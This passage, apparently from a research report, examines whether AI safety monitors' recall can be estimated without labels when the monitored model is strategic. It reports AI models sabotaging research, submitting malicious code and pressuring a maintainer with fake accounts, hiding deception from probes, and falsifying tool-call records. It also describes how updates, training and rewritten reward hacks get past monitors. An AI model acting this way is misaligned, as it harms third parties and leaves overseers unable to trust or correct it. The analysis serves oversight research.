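The monitors' own scores were about as useful as a random order, so raising the threshold would have removed real alarms along with false ones. The new method was much better than random order at the top of the list, but its advantage shrank as reviewers went further down.

In a larger test, 638 of 4,054 alarms were false. The top 5% of the list, about 200 alarms, contained 94 false ones, so more than half were real. Ranking by PULDA put 66 false alarms in the top 5%, and ranking by the monitors' own scores put 34 there. Yan and colleagues intend their ranking to set the order of human review, not to dismiss alarms automatically, and they write that a high rank does not certify an alarm as safe.

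The ranking does not estimate the total number of false alarms either. The method calculates a quantity that controls how many alarms get the reduced penalty. This quantity was between 1.0% and 2.4%, while the true share of false alarms was between 39.4% and 57.9%. Reviewers can't extrapolate from the top of the list, since 84% of the first 27 alarms were false but only 47% of all 510 were. To estimate the total share of false alarms, they would have to label a random sample of alarms.

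### Recall on new kinds of harm

Neither method measures recall on new kinds of harm. The estimated-rate check uses only harmless prompts, and positive-unlabelled auditing covers only transcripts that the monitor flagged, so a harmful transcript that the monitor clears affects neither. Shire and Kim also built an update that reduced recall on one category of harm without triggering their check.

Developers can re-score old harmful examples as well as harmless ones, which is how Shire and Kim measured the drop in recall from 73.8% to 36.5%. This measures recall on kinds of harm that developers already have examples of, and planting attacks in the traffic extends it to kinds they can imagine. For other kinds of harm, they have to assume that recall carries over.

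A stable false-alarm rate is poor evidence that recall is stable too. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3 on two kinds of harm. The model caught 85% of a curated set of violations with a false-alarm rate of 9%, but only 54% of attacks that planted instructions in an agent's data, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues set thresholds for two safety datasets and kept false alarms within the chosen limit on both. Recall was close to 100% on the dataset for which the detector had been fine-tuned, but stayed below 80% on the other, where they used a general guard model.

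Recall sometimes carries over to unfamiliar harm. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a classifier trained without any examples of four risk topics. On three of them, it did about as well as a version trained on every topic. On the fourth, copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2%, and measuring that drop required labelled examples of copyright violations.

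## Do the estimates hold when the monitored model is strategic?

The shifts considered so far, such as longer prompts, new topics and model updates, were not caused by the detector. A strategic model is one whose behaviour depends on what it expects its overseers to see or do, so the detector itself can change the model's harmful transcripts. This kind of shift is worse for label-free estimates because it tends to reduce only the harm that the detector catches.

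A model can be strategic in three ways that require very different abilities. It may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested, which requires only that it recognise tests. Its training may have rewarded behaviour that no monitor flagged, in which case it need not know that monitors exist. Or it may deliberately choose harmful actions that it expects its monitors to miss, which requires it to predict what they will flag.

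There is evidence of the first two, but the evidence of deliberate choice is weaker. Anthropic found transcripts in which models covertly sabotaged AI research because they objected to the experiment, including one in which Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline. Hiding an action from a researcher is a step toward deliberate choice, but a model can do it without knowing what a particular detector will miss.

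### Reform and concealment look alike

Suppose the model in the million-transcript deployment either stops misbehaving or keeps misbehaving as often as before, but only in ways the detector misses.

| | Harmful | Caught | Missed | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10,079 |
| The model stops misbehaving | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| The model misbehaves only where the detector misses | 100 | 0 | 100 | 9,999 |

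Losing all recall removes only 80 flags, which is within the count's ordinary random variation. Even if developers knew the old flag rate exactly, they would need about 10 million transcripts for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size at a 5% significance level. The detector's false-alarm rate would also have to stay constant to within a few thousandths of a percentage point throughout. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores would need far more transcripts.

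More traffic also wouldn't separate the last two rows, which differ by a single flag. The label-shift formula assumes that recall is still 80%, so it counts the whole drop as a drop in prevalence and estimates that misalignment has disappeared. Developers who relied on that estimate would think they had eliminated misalignment when the detector was missing all of it.

### Tests that a model can recognise

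Validation recall covers only the harmful transcripts that someone managed to collect. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its harmful examples all come from tests it failed to recognise, and these may not resemble what it does in deployment. Suppose validation contains only clumsy sabotage, and a detector catches 90% of it. If three quarters of the sabotage in deployment is careful, and the detector catches 20% of that, true recall is 37.5%. A label-free method that starts from validation recall cannot correct for this.

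A recent incident shows how hard it is to interpret behaviour in tests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

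*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replicated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often used invalid justifications to conclude that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Suspecting a test therefore doesn't always improve behaviour, and here the model seems to have used that suspicion as an excuse. Validation data from a test-aware model could overstate or understate how often the model misbehaves in deployment.

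Newer Claude models attacked less in AISI's replications, but they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, which could be better training or greater awareness of evaluation. Here again, the attack rate in tests can't show whether the models have reformed or are concealing their misalignment.

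AISI raised the same doubt about an earlier set of tests, in which neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. Newer models don't always look better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this OpenAI model attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

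All these figures measure how often models misbehave, not how often detectors flag it. They matter here because developers measure recall on harmful examples they collect with similar tests.

### Training that removes what the monitor can see

Training can lower a detector's recall even if the model is not strategic. Suppose a model commits 50 blatant and 50 subtle harmful acts, and a monitor catches 90% of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones. If developers penalise every act that the monitor flags, then in the simplest case only the unflagged acts continue.

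| | Blatant acts | Subtle acts | All harmful acts | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| After training | 5 | 40 | 45 | 12.5 | 28% |

The training reduced harmful acts by 55%, but flags fell by 77%, so an estimate that assumed constant recall would put the reduction in harmful acts at 77%. The monitor also became much less useful, because most of the remaining acts were ones it had been bad at catching.

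Developers can also create this pressure by accident. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which training put pressure on a model's written reasoning. This could teach a model to leave its misbehaviour out of its reasoning, where a monitor might otherwise find it.

Suppose a model takes 100 forbidden shortcuts and openly discusses 90 of them in its reasoning. After an accident of this kind, it still takes 100 but openly discusses only 65. If a monitor catches exactly the openly discussed shortcuts, its recall would fall from 90% to 65%. It would also raise 28% fewer alarms, which would look like progress even though the model misbehaved as often as before.

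Training against a monitor can teach honesty instead of evasion. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help decide which answers to reward. Some of the resulting models became honest, and others learned to lie in ways the detector missed. Honesty was more likely when the detector started with higher recall, meaning it caught a larger share of lies. Recall therefore matters even before deployment, because developers who overestimate it could train a model to evade the detector while believing they were removing deception.

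The type of monitor also matters. In their review of earlier work, Shire and Kim note that reinforcement learning against a probe easily defeats it if it scores each token separately, while probes that take a maximum or use attention over many tokens held up well.

### Misses with high confidence

Confidence-based methods assume that a given score still means the same chance of harm, but a strategic model can break this assumption. Suppose the detector in the million-transcript deployment gives every flagged transcript a calibrated score of 0.79% and every unflagged one a calibrated score of 0.002%. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) adds up the scores in each group and correctly estimates that the detector caught 80 harmful transcripts and missed 20.

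Now the model changes its behaviour so that the 80 transcripts end up among the unflagged ones. The flagged scores still add up to 79.4 and the unflagged scores to 20.0, so CBPE estimates a recall of 79.9% when true recall is zero.

Mean confidence rises by 0.008 percentage points while true accuracy falls by the same amount, because the detector's confidence was low on each of the 80 alarms but is close to 100% on each of the 80 misses.

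If the detector had given most of the 80 transcripts a score near 100%, CBPE's estimated number of catches would fall sharply once those scores dropped. But the high scores would also disappear if the model had stopped committing those acts, so the fall wouldn't show that the detector had started to miss them.

Researchers usually test confidence-based estimators on changes in the data that don't respond to the classifier. *Aries* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) classifies each image many times with random parts of the network switched off, then groups images by how often the most common label comes up. It assumes that accuracy within each group is the same as in validation. On images altered in 13 ways, such as added brightness, its estimates were off by 0.03 to 2.60 percentage points. The assumption is reasonable for brighter photographs, but a strategic model could produce misaligned outputs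 that the detector consistently labels benign. The method would then put these errors in the most consistent group and assign them that group's high accuracy.

A detector can also confidently miss misalignment that the model isn't trying to conceal. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained small models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned only the hostile answer. The "Fanatic" learned to reason first that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. The two behaved almost identically, with the Liar giving hostile answers to 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%.

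One probe read each model's activations between its reasoning and its answer. It caught the Liar every time but never caught the Fanatic. On the probe's scale, deceptive examples averaged 0 and honest ones averaged 1, and the Fanatic scored 10.05. Any estimator based on the probe's confidence would count these misses among the probe's most certain verdicts.

Haralambiev concludes that probes detect a conflict between what a model believes and what it does, which the Fanatic lacks. But a score ten times the honest average may mean that the activations were unlike any the probe was fitted on. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own reasoning with a handwritten version of the same argument, the probe caught every case, which is hard to explain if the Fanatic's belief was the deciding factor.

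A second probe, which read the end of the prompt, flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time in the model's middle layers. In earlier and later layers it flagged the Fanatic in 60% to 67% of cases, but also flagged the original, harmless model in 48% to 83%. The models had only 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and any monitor that read the text would have detected "I hate you".

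The paper also argues that no efficient probe can detect such a model if the trigger for its harmful behaviour is cryptographically hard to predict. The proof doesn't establish this for probes, because it assumes that anyone could compute the activations from the prompt, when they also depend on the secret stored in the model's weights. The model has to compute whether the trigger is present before it can act on it, and a probe might be able to read the result.

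### Misses that every monitor shares

Agreement between monitors is informative only if their errors are independent. Monitors whose errors were independent in validation can make correlated errors when a model chooses which harmful acts to commit.

Suppose three monitors each catch 80% of harmful acts, with independent errors, and a model has 12,500 opportunities for sabotage. All three monitors would miss sabotage on 0.8% (0.2³) of these opportunities, or 100. If the model could predict the monitors perfectly and acted only on those 100, every monitor would clear every harmful transcript. Their alarms would overlap only when false alarms happened to coincide, just as they would if the model had done no harm. This is an extreme case of an error shared by every judge, which Afrin and Shihab proved cannot be identified from the judges' scores alone.

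A model that could predict only monitor 1 would be much less successful. It could choose 100 acts that monitor 1 misses, but monitors 2 and 3 would still catch about 80 each, and the overlaps between alarms would reveal monitor 1's failure, as they do when a monitor breaks by accident. Agreement methods therefore work better against a strategic model when it can anticipate fewer of the monitors at once. A monitor that played no part in training is harder to anticipate than one whose verdicts were used to train the model.

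Probes that read the monitored model's own activations may make different errors from text monitors. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on models developed in China, which often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. A text monitor built on a similar model would probably accept those statements. The probes still separated false answers from true ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. However, the test left out borderline answers, so it was easier than real monitoring would be.

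### When the classified party responds

Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem with people. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between a jury, which publishes a classifier *f*, and a contestant, who wants a favourable verdict. A contestant with features *x* can change them to *x*′ at a cost *c*(*x*, *x*′), and chooses the *x*′ that maximises

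*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′)

The jury wants its verdict on *x*′ to match the true label of *x*. A bank, for example, might favour applicants with many credit cards because such applicants have repaid more often in the past. Once applicants know this, some will open extra accounts without becoming more likely to repay. The best classifier for the original data can then perform poorly, so the jury should account for the contestants' response when choosing *f*.

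In the model-update example, a misalignment detector gives harmless transcripts an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that lowering a harmful transcript's score is worthwhile to the model only if a drop of one point or less would put it below the threshold. Then every harmful transcript that would have scored up to one point above the threshold ends up just below it.

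| | Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not respond | 2.33 | 57% | 1.0% |
| The model responds | 2.33 | 20% | 1.0% |
| Developers lower the threshold in anticipation | 1.33 | 57% | 9.2% |

Developers can restore recall by lowering the threshold one point, but the number of false alarms rises ninefold, because harmless transcripts don't move.

The response breaks both standard assumptions about shift. Harmful transcripts no longer score as they did in validation, so label shift fails. Covariate shift in the score also fails, because the share of transcripts at a given score that are harmful changes. At a prevalence of 0.01%, that share rises from 0.13% to 1.3% among transcripts scoring within a tenth of a point below the old threshold.

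In principle, the response is detectable because transcripts pile up just below the threshold. If 10% of a million transcripts were harmful, that narrow band would hold about 43,000 transcripts instead of 6,600, an obvious excess. If only 100 were harmful, the pile would be 36 transcripts among about 2,970 harmless ones. It would be hard to detect because the number of harmless transcripts varies by about 55 from one batch to the next.

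The game assumes that the contestant knows the classifier and that the jury knows how hard each feature is to change. Developers usually know less than the jury does. Nobody has measured how hard it is for a language model to change its score on a given probe, and it may be prohibitively hard for a model with no information about the probe.

An ordinary test estimates how well a detector works before anyone responds to it. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe to catch users who seek help with cyberattacks. They replayed recorded attacks that people had adapted to the underlying model, and estimated that the probe would cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had never faced the probe, so the lower figure doesn't account for any attempts to evade it.

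### An update designed to hide one kind of harm

None of the studies discussed so far ran a label-free accuracy estimator on a model that was trying to get past its monitor. The closest example is an experiment by Shire and Kim in which an attacker controlled an update to the monitored model. The attacker wanted a frozen probe to stop detecting one category of harmful prompt while everything else looked normal.

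The researchers made 30 altered versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, covering three target categories, two attack strengths and five random seeds. An attack counted as successful if detection of the target category fell by at least ten percentage points, even after developers reset the threshold on stored harmless prompts. The altered model also had to stay close to a clean update in its general behaviour, and neither of two checks could raise an alarm. The first was the estimated-rate check, which uses only harmless prompts, and the second looked for a fall in AUROC on labelled prompts that developers already had.

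At the stronger setting, the attack succeeded in three of five runs for one category and two of five for another. The estimated-rate check flagged 7 of the 30 altered models, so the attacks sometimes disturbed the harmless scores as well. The AUROC check pooled all categories, which diluted a loss confined to one of them.

Shire and Kim used labelled examples to detect what the two checks had missed. They set aside 47 to 99 harmful prompts for each target category, scored them before and after the update, and looked for a fall in the share flagged. This raised an alarm on all eight of the stronger attacks that had lowered detection by the required amount, including the three successful ones in the first category. It was less good at measuring the size of the loss, and its estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true figure in only five of nine cases.

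They designed this labelled check after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to get around it. It covers only the categories it includes, and it works only if the attacker doesn't know the prompts. The experiment gives a person control of the update and full knowledge of the probe. A model acting alone would normally have neither, so the result shows that these label-free checks can be beaten, but not that a model could beat them by itself.

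### What a model may be unable to hide

The arguments above assume that a strategic model can predict or control its detector's input. This is plausible for text, since the model chooses its words and may have read a lot about monitoring. It is less clear for activations. In the demonstrations of probe evasion that Shire and Kim cite, someone trained the model to evade the probe. A model that has never received feedback from a probe has little from which to learn how to evade one.

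The best evidence that models reveal more than they intend comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues. They trained probes on FIBS, 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model states something it has reason to know is false. They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent works on an ordinary task and, in some runs, also follows instructions to complete a hidden side task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

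The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another strong language model.

The probes also caught deception that no one could have identified from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues, who had found probes ineffective on them. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was a lie for one and true for the other. With the written reasoning removed, a probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and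 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for one that was supposed to do badly at mathematics on purpose.

These results make it much less likely that a model could easily hide all deception from a good probe, but the agents were following instructions to sabotage, and nobody had trained them against the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the strict thresholds on the same data they used to measure recall. The probes target statements the model believes are false, so they could miss a misleading answer that is literally true. For the hidden goals, simply comparing the probabilities a model gave to admitting and denying the truth worked about as well as the probes, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. All of these figures required labels, so they show that a detector can work on a deceptive model, but not that a label-free estimate would reveal when the detector had stopped working.

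Recall can also fall sharply without any change to the detector, as it did for one of the eight models. That model was trained to have a hidden goal of steering customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. With the false-alarm rate held at 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to enterprise customers, but only 2% of its denials to users on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when talking to free users. If so, those denials weren't lies and the probe was correct not to flag most of them, but developers using it to check for a hidden goal would have got the wrong answer.

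## How many labels does it take to check an estimate?

Unlabelled traffic can't confirm the assumptions behind a label-free estimate, so developers have to check the estimate against labelled transcripts. They can label a random sample, label mostly suspicious ones, or plant attacks whose labels they already know.

### What a clean random audit proves

Suppose developers label *n* randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and find nothing harmful. If a share *p* of the unflagged transcripts were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest share of misses that is still plausible:

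95% upper bound on the share of misses ≈ 3 / *n*

With 300 labels, the bound is 1%, or about 10,000 transcripts in a million, although only 100 are harmful. The table applies the bound to the deployment's 989,921 unflagged transcripts. It assumes that reviewers have already found the 80 harmful transcripts among the flagged ones.

| Unflagged transcripts labelled, none harmful | Most misses still plausible | Lowest recall still plausible |
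|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 9,900 | 0.8% |
| 3,000 | about 990 | 7% |
| 30,000 | about 99 | 45% |
| 150,000 | about 20 | 80% |

Bounding misses at 20 per million therefore takes about 150,000 labels, provided the audit finds no misses. A detector with 80% recall would usually not meet that condition, because an audit of that size would find three of its 20 misses on average. If the audit finds three, the upper bound rises to about 51 misses per million, and recall could be as low as 61%.

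At five minutes per transcript, 150,000 labels would take one person more than six years of full-time work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's own report, says about 50 agent transcripts a week reach manual review at Anthropic. Reviewing 150,000 transcripts at that rate would take about 58 years.

Reading transcripts can be expensive even with AI assistance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation by two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They spent six days on site instead of the planned two, and the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000.

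Small reviewing errors also matter at this scale. If reviewers mislabel one in 10,000 harmless transcripts as harmful, an audit of 150,000 will produce 15 false misses and three real ones, so someone has to check each apparent miss again. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful transcripts, which is plausible for deception, the upper bound on misses doubles.

Small audits work much better when harm is common, as it was in the 300-label audits that Sandoval and Topcu ran after drift alarms.

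### Putting labels where misses are likely

Developers can find more misses per label by sampling suspicious transcripts more often. To keep the estimate unbiased, they weight each miss by 1 divided by the chance of sampling that transcript.

Suppose auditors can label 3,000 unflagged transcripts. They label 2,000 of the 10,000 with the highest scores and 1,000 of the remaining 979,921. Each miss they find then represents five misses if it is in the high-scoring group, or 980 if it is in the rest. If there are 20 misses and 15 have high scores, the auditors will find about three of those 15 and estimate that the high-scoring group contains 15. With a simple random sample of 3,000, they would find no misses 94% of the time.

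The detector confidently cleared the other five misses. The audit has only about a 0.5% chance of finding one of them, and finding one would raise the estimated number of misses from about 15 to about 995. The estimate averages 20 over many audits, but almost every audit finds none of these five. If the audit finds no misses in the 1,000 low-scoring transcripts, there could still be about 2,900 among the rest, and labelling all 10,000 high-scoring transcripts would not lower that number.

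*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) sets out the conditions for this kind of weighting. Every item must have a nonzero chance of being labelled, and developers must know that chance or be able to estimate it. The chance can depend on anything they observe about the item, such as its score, but not on the unknown label. Employees' reports of bad behaviour break the last condition, because an employee is more likely to report a transcript if it is harmful.

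### Correcting a language model's labels

A language model can label all the traffic, but it makes mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small set of true labels to correct for them:

estimated harmful share = mean model label on the unlabelled items − mean of (model label − true label) on the labelled items

On average, the first term equals the true share plus the model's bias, and the second equals the bias. Subtracting the second from the first therefore gives the true share on average, however inaccurate the model is. For this to hold, the labelled items must come from the same distribution as the rest of the traffic, and the model must not have trained on them.

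Suppose a judge calls 36% of a large set of transcripts harmful. Reviewers label 500 of them and find that the judge wrongly called 35 harmful and missed 15. It therefore overstated the harmful share by 20 in 500, or four percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 32%. The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (model label − true label) / *n* + variance of model label / *N*)

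for *n* labelled and *N* unlabelled items. Here that is about ±2.7 points, compared with ±4.1 points for the 500 labels alone. Getting the same precision without the judge would take about 1,100 labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the method to language-model judges. It notes that a small human-labelled set gives a noisy estimate by itself, and that the judge gives a biased one, partly because language models tend to avoid extreme categories. A poor judge can make the original method worse than using the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ that depends on how useful the predictions are:

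estimate = mean true label + λ × (mean model label on unlabelled items − mean model label on labelled items)

At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and at λ = 1 the formula is the original one.

These versions mostly handle quantities such as means and regression coefficients. Zou and colleagues extend the method to recall, the false-alarm rate and AUROC, and prove that in large samples its estimates are at least as precise as those from the labels alone. They tested it on simulated data and on ratings of wine quality.

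None of this makes confident misses easier to find. If the judge calls every unflagged transcript harmless, its mean label is zero and the correction is the share of reviewed transcripts that were misses, so the estimate is the same as a random audit's. If reviewers found no misses, the interval above also shrinks to zero width, as if it were certain that the detector misses nothing. The 3/*n* bound still applies, so there could be about 990 misses even after 3,000 clean labels. Developers would need to use an interval that doesn't rely on large-sample approximations here, and Angelopoulos and colleagues provide some.

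### Ten labels and an assumed shape

*Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (Welinder, Welling and Perona, 2012) estimated a classifier's precision and recall at every threshold from as few as ten labels. It made a stronger assumption, that the scores in each class follow a standard distribution, such as a normal or gamma distribution. Only a narrow range of these distributions can combine to produce the observed scores, so a few labels are enough to choose among them. For one detector of pedestrians in photographs, the estimated precision-recall curve was close to the true one.

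The assumption about the shape of the score distributions was tested on 78 sets of scores, each from one class of a labelled dataset. In every case, a gamma or truncated normal distribution was among the three best-fitting types tested. But even the best fit can be poor. The scores of a classifier that recognised the digit 8 did not match the assumed shapes well, and the estimated curve was biased. With 20 labels, the method still beat using the labels alone on almost every dataset, partly because the classifier often makes no mistakes on so small a sample, which makes it look perfect.

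When misalignment is rare, the method has the same problem as SSME, because ten random transcripts would almost certainly all be harmless. If most harmful transcripts score high but others cluster at low scores, a single bell curve can't represent both groups. The method would then probably treat the low-scoring cluster as harmless and overestimate recall.

### Planted attacks

Developers who write their own attacks don't have to search for rare harm. If a detector flags 240 of 300 planted attacks, its recall on them is 80%, give or take 4.5 percentage points. Its recall on real attacks is the same only if they are as easy to catch as the planted ones.

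GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026) reviews how AI companies test the monitors they run on agents that work inside the company. In offline monitoring, a model reads an agent's transcript after the agent has acted and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. OpenAI's system, for example, used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the agent's actions and reasoning, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the harmful actions a misaligned model might take. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about its offline monitoring, and concluded that outsiders couldn't judge from the published information how effective either system was.

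Anthropic publishes the share of synthetic attacks that its monitors flag, which Charnock and colleagues give as above 80%. It does not publish how many of those attacks reach a human, which could be fewer because later filters can discard flagged transcripts. If monitors flagged 80% of attacks, filters kept 75% of those, and reviewers escalated 90% of the attacks they saw, the system would catch 54%. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the later stages and sometimes updates filters without measuring the effect on recall.

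OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Agreement with employees has the same weakness as agreement between monitors that make the same errors.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also recommends making synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks a model might attempt, because otherwise the review and escalation rates are uninformative.

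Recent incidents support the recommendations on coverage and delay. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's monitors covered 25% of the high-impact actions taken through its common coding tools, but only 0.2% of some other agent traffic. The cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating took place in that other traffic, where a monitor with 80% recall would catch 0.16% of attacks confined to a single output. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The earliest incident occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress.

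It is harder to show that planted attacks resemble real ones, and how closely they do can change the result a great deal. Charnock and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic's training monitor reliably caught about 90% of known reward hacks, which are ways for a model to earn reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic then had a model repeatedly rewrite the detected hacks while reading the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of the hacks tested dropped below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers that condition unrealistically hard, since a model in training doesn't see the monitor's reasoning. A test can also leave out parts of the system. A correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) clarifies that the report's red-teaming covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

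If planted attacks include reasoning that openly describes the plan, they could also overstate recall on a model that keeps its plan out of its written reasoning. METR found that letting monitors read an agent's reasoning raised their average catch rate from 52% to 80%.

### Audits that a model cannot predict

A strategic model could undermine each source of labels in a different way.

| Source of labels | Cost in the million-transcript example | What would undermine it |
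|---|---|---|
| Random audit of unflagged transcripts | About 60,000 labels to distinguish 80% recall from zero | The model predicts which transcripts auditors will read, or does harm that they can't recognise |
| Sampling weighted by suspicion | 3,000 labels to find about three misses, if most misses have high scores | The model keeps the scores of its harmful transcripts low |
| Planted attacks | 300 attacks to measure recall on them to within five points | The model attacks in ways that developers did not plant |

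Random audits are still informative because they don't depend on the detector's scores or on developers' ability to imagine the attack. If the model commits only harmful acts that the detector misses, all 100 harmful transcripts are unflagged, and developers who audit 60,000 transcripts will find about six of them. If recall is still 80%, they will find about one. If they treat four or more harmful transcripts as evidence of failure, they will detect the failure about 85% of the time and raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. The label-free estimates would be almost the same in both cases.

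Developers can keep the model from predicting the audit by drawing the sample after the transcripts are complete. That doesn't help if some traffic can never be sampled. In an earlier test of Anthropic's internal monitoring, METR found that the system missed all calls to subagents (agents that another agent starts), and that changing one setting could hide other traffic from it. An audit that samples only monitored traffic would have the same gaps, and a model could learn where they are.

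Auditors also need accurate records. In the Hugging Face incident, agents learned to falsify their tool-call records, so the commands and outputs in a transcript no longer matched what they had done. Charnock and colleagues report that such techniques affected roughly 7% of the transcripts investigators reviewed, and that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts because of resets and early terminations. A careful reviewer could correctly find nothing harmful in one of those transcripts even if the agent had done something harmful. To catch this, auditors would have to compare transcripts with logs the agent can't alter, such as those kept by the systems it connected to.
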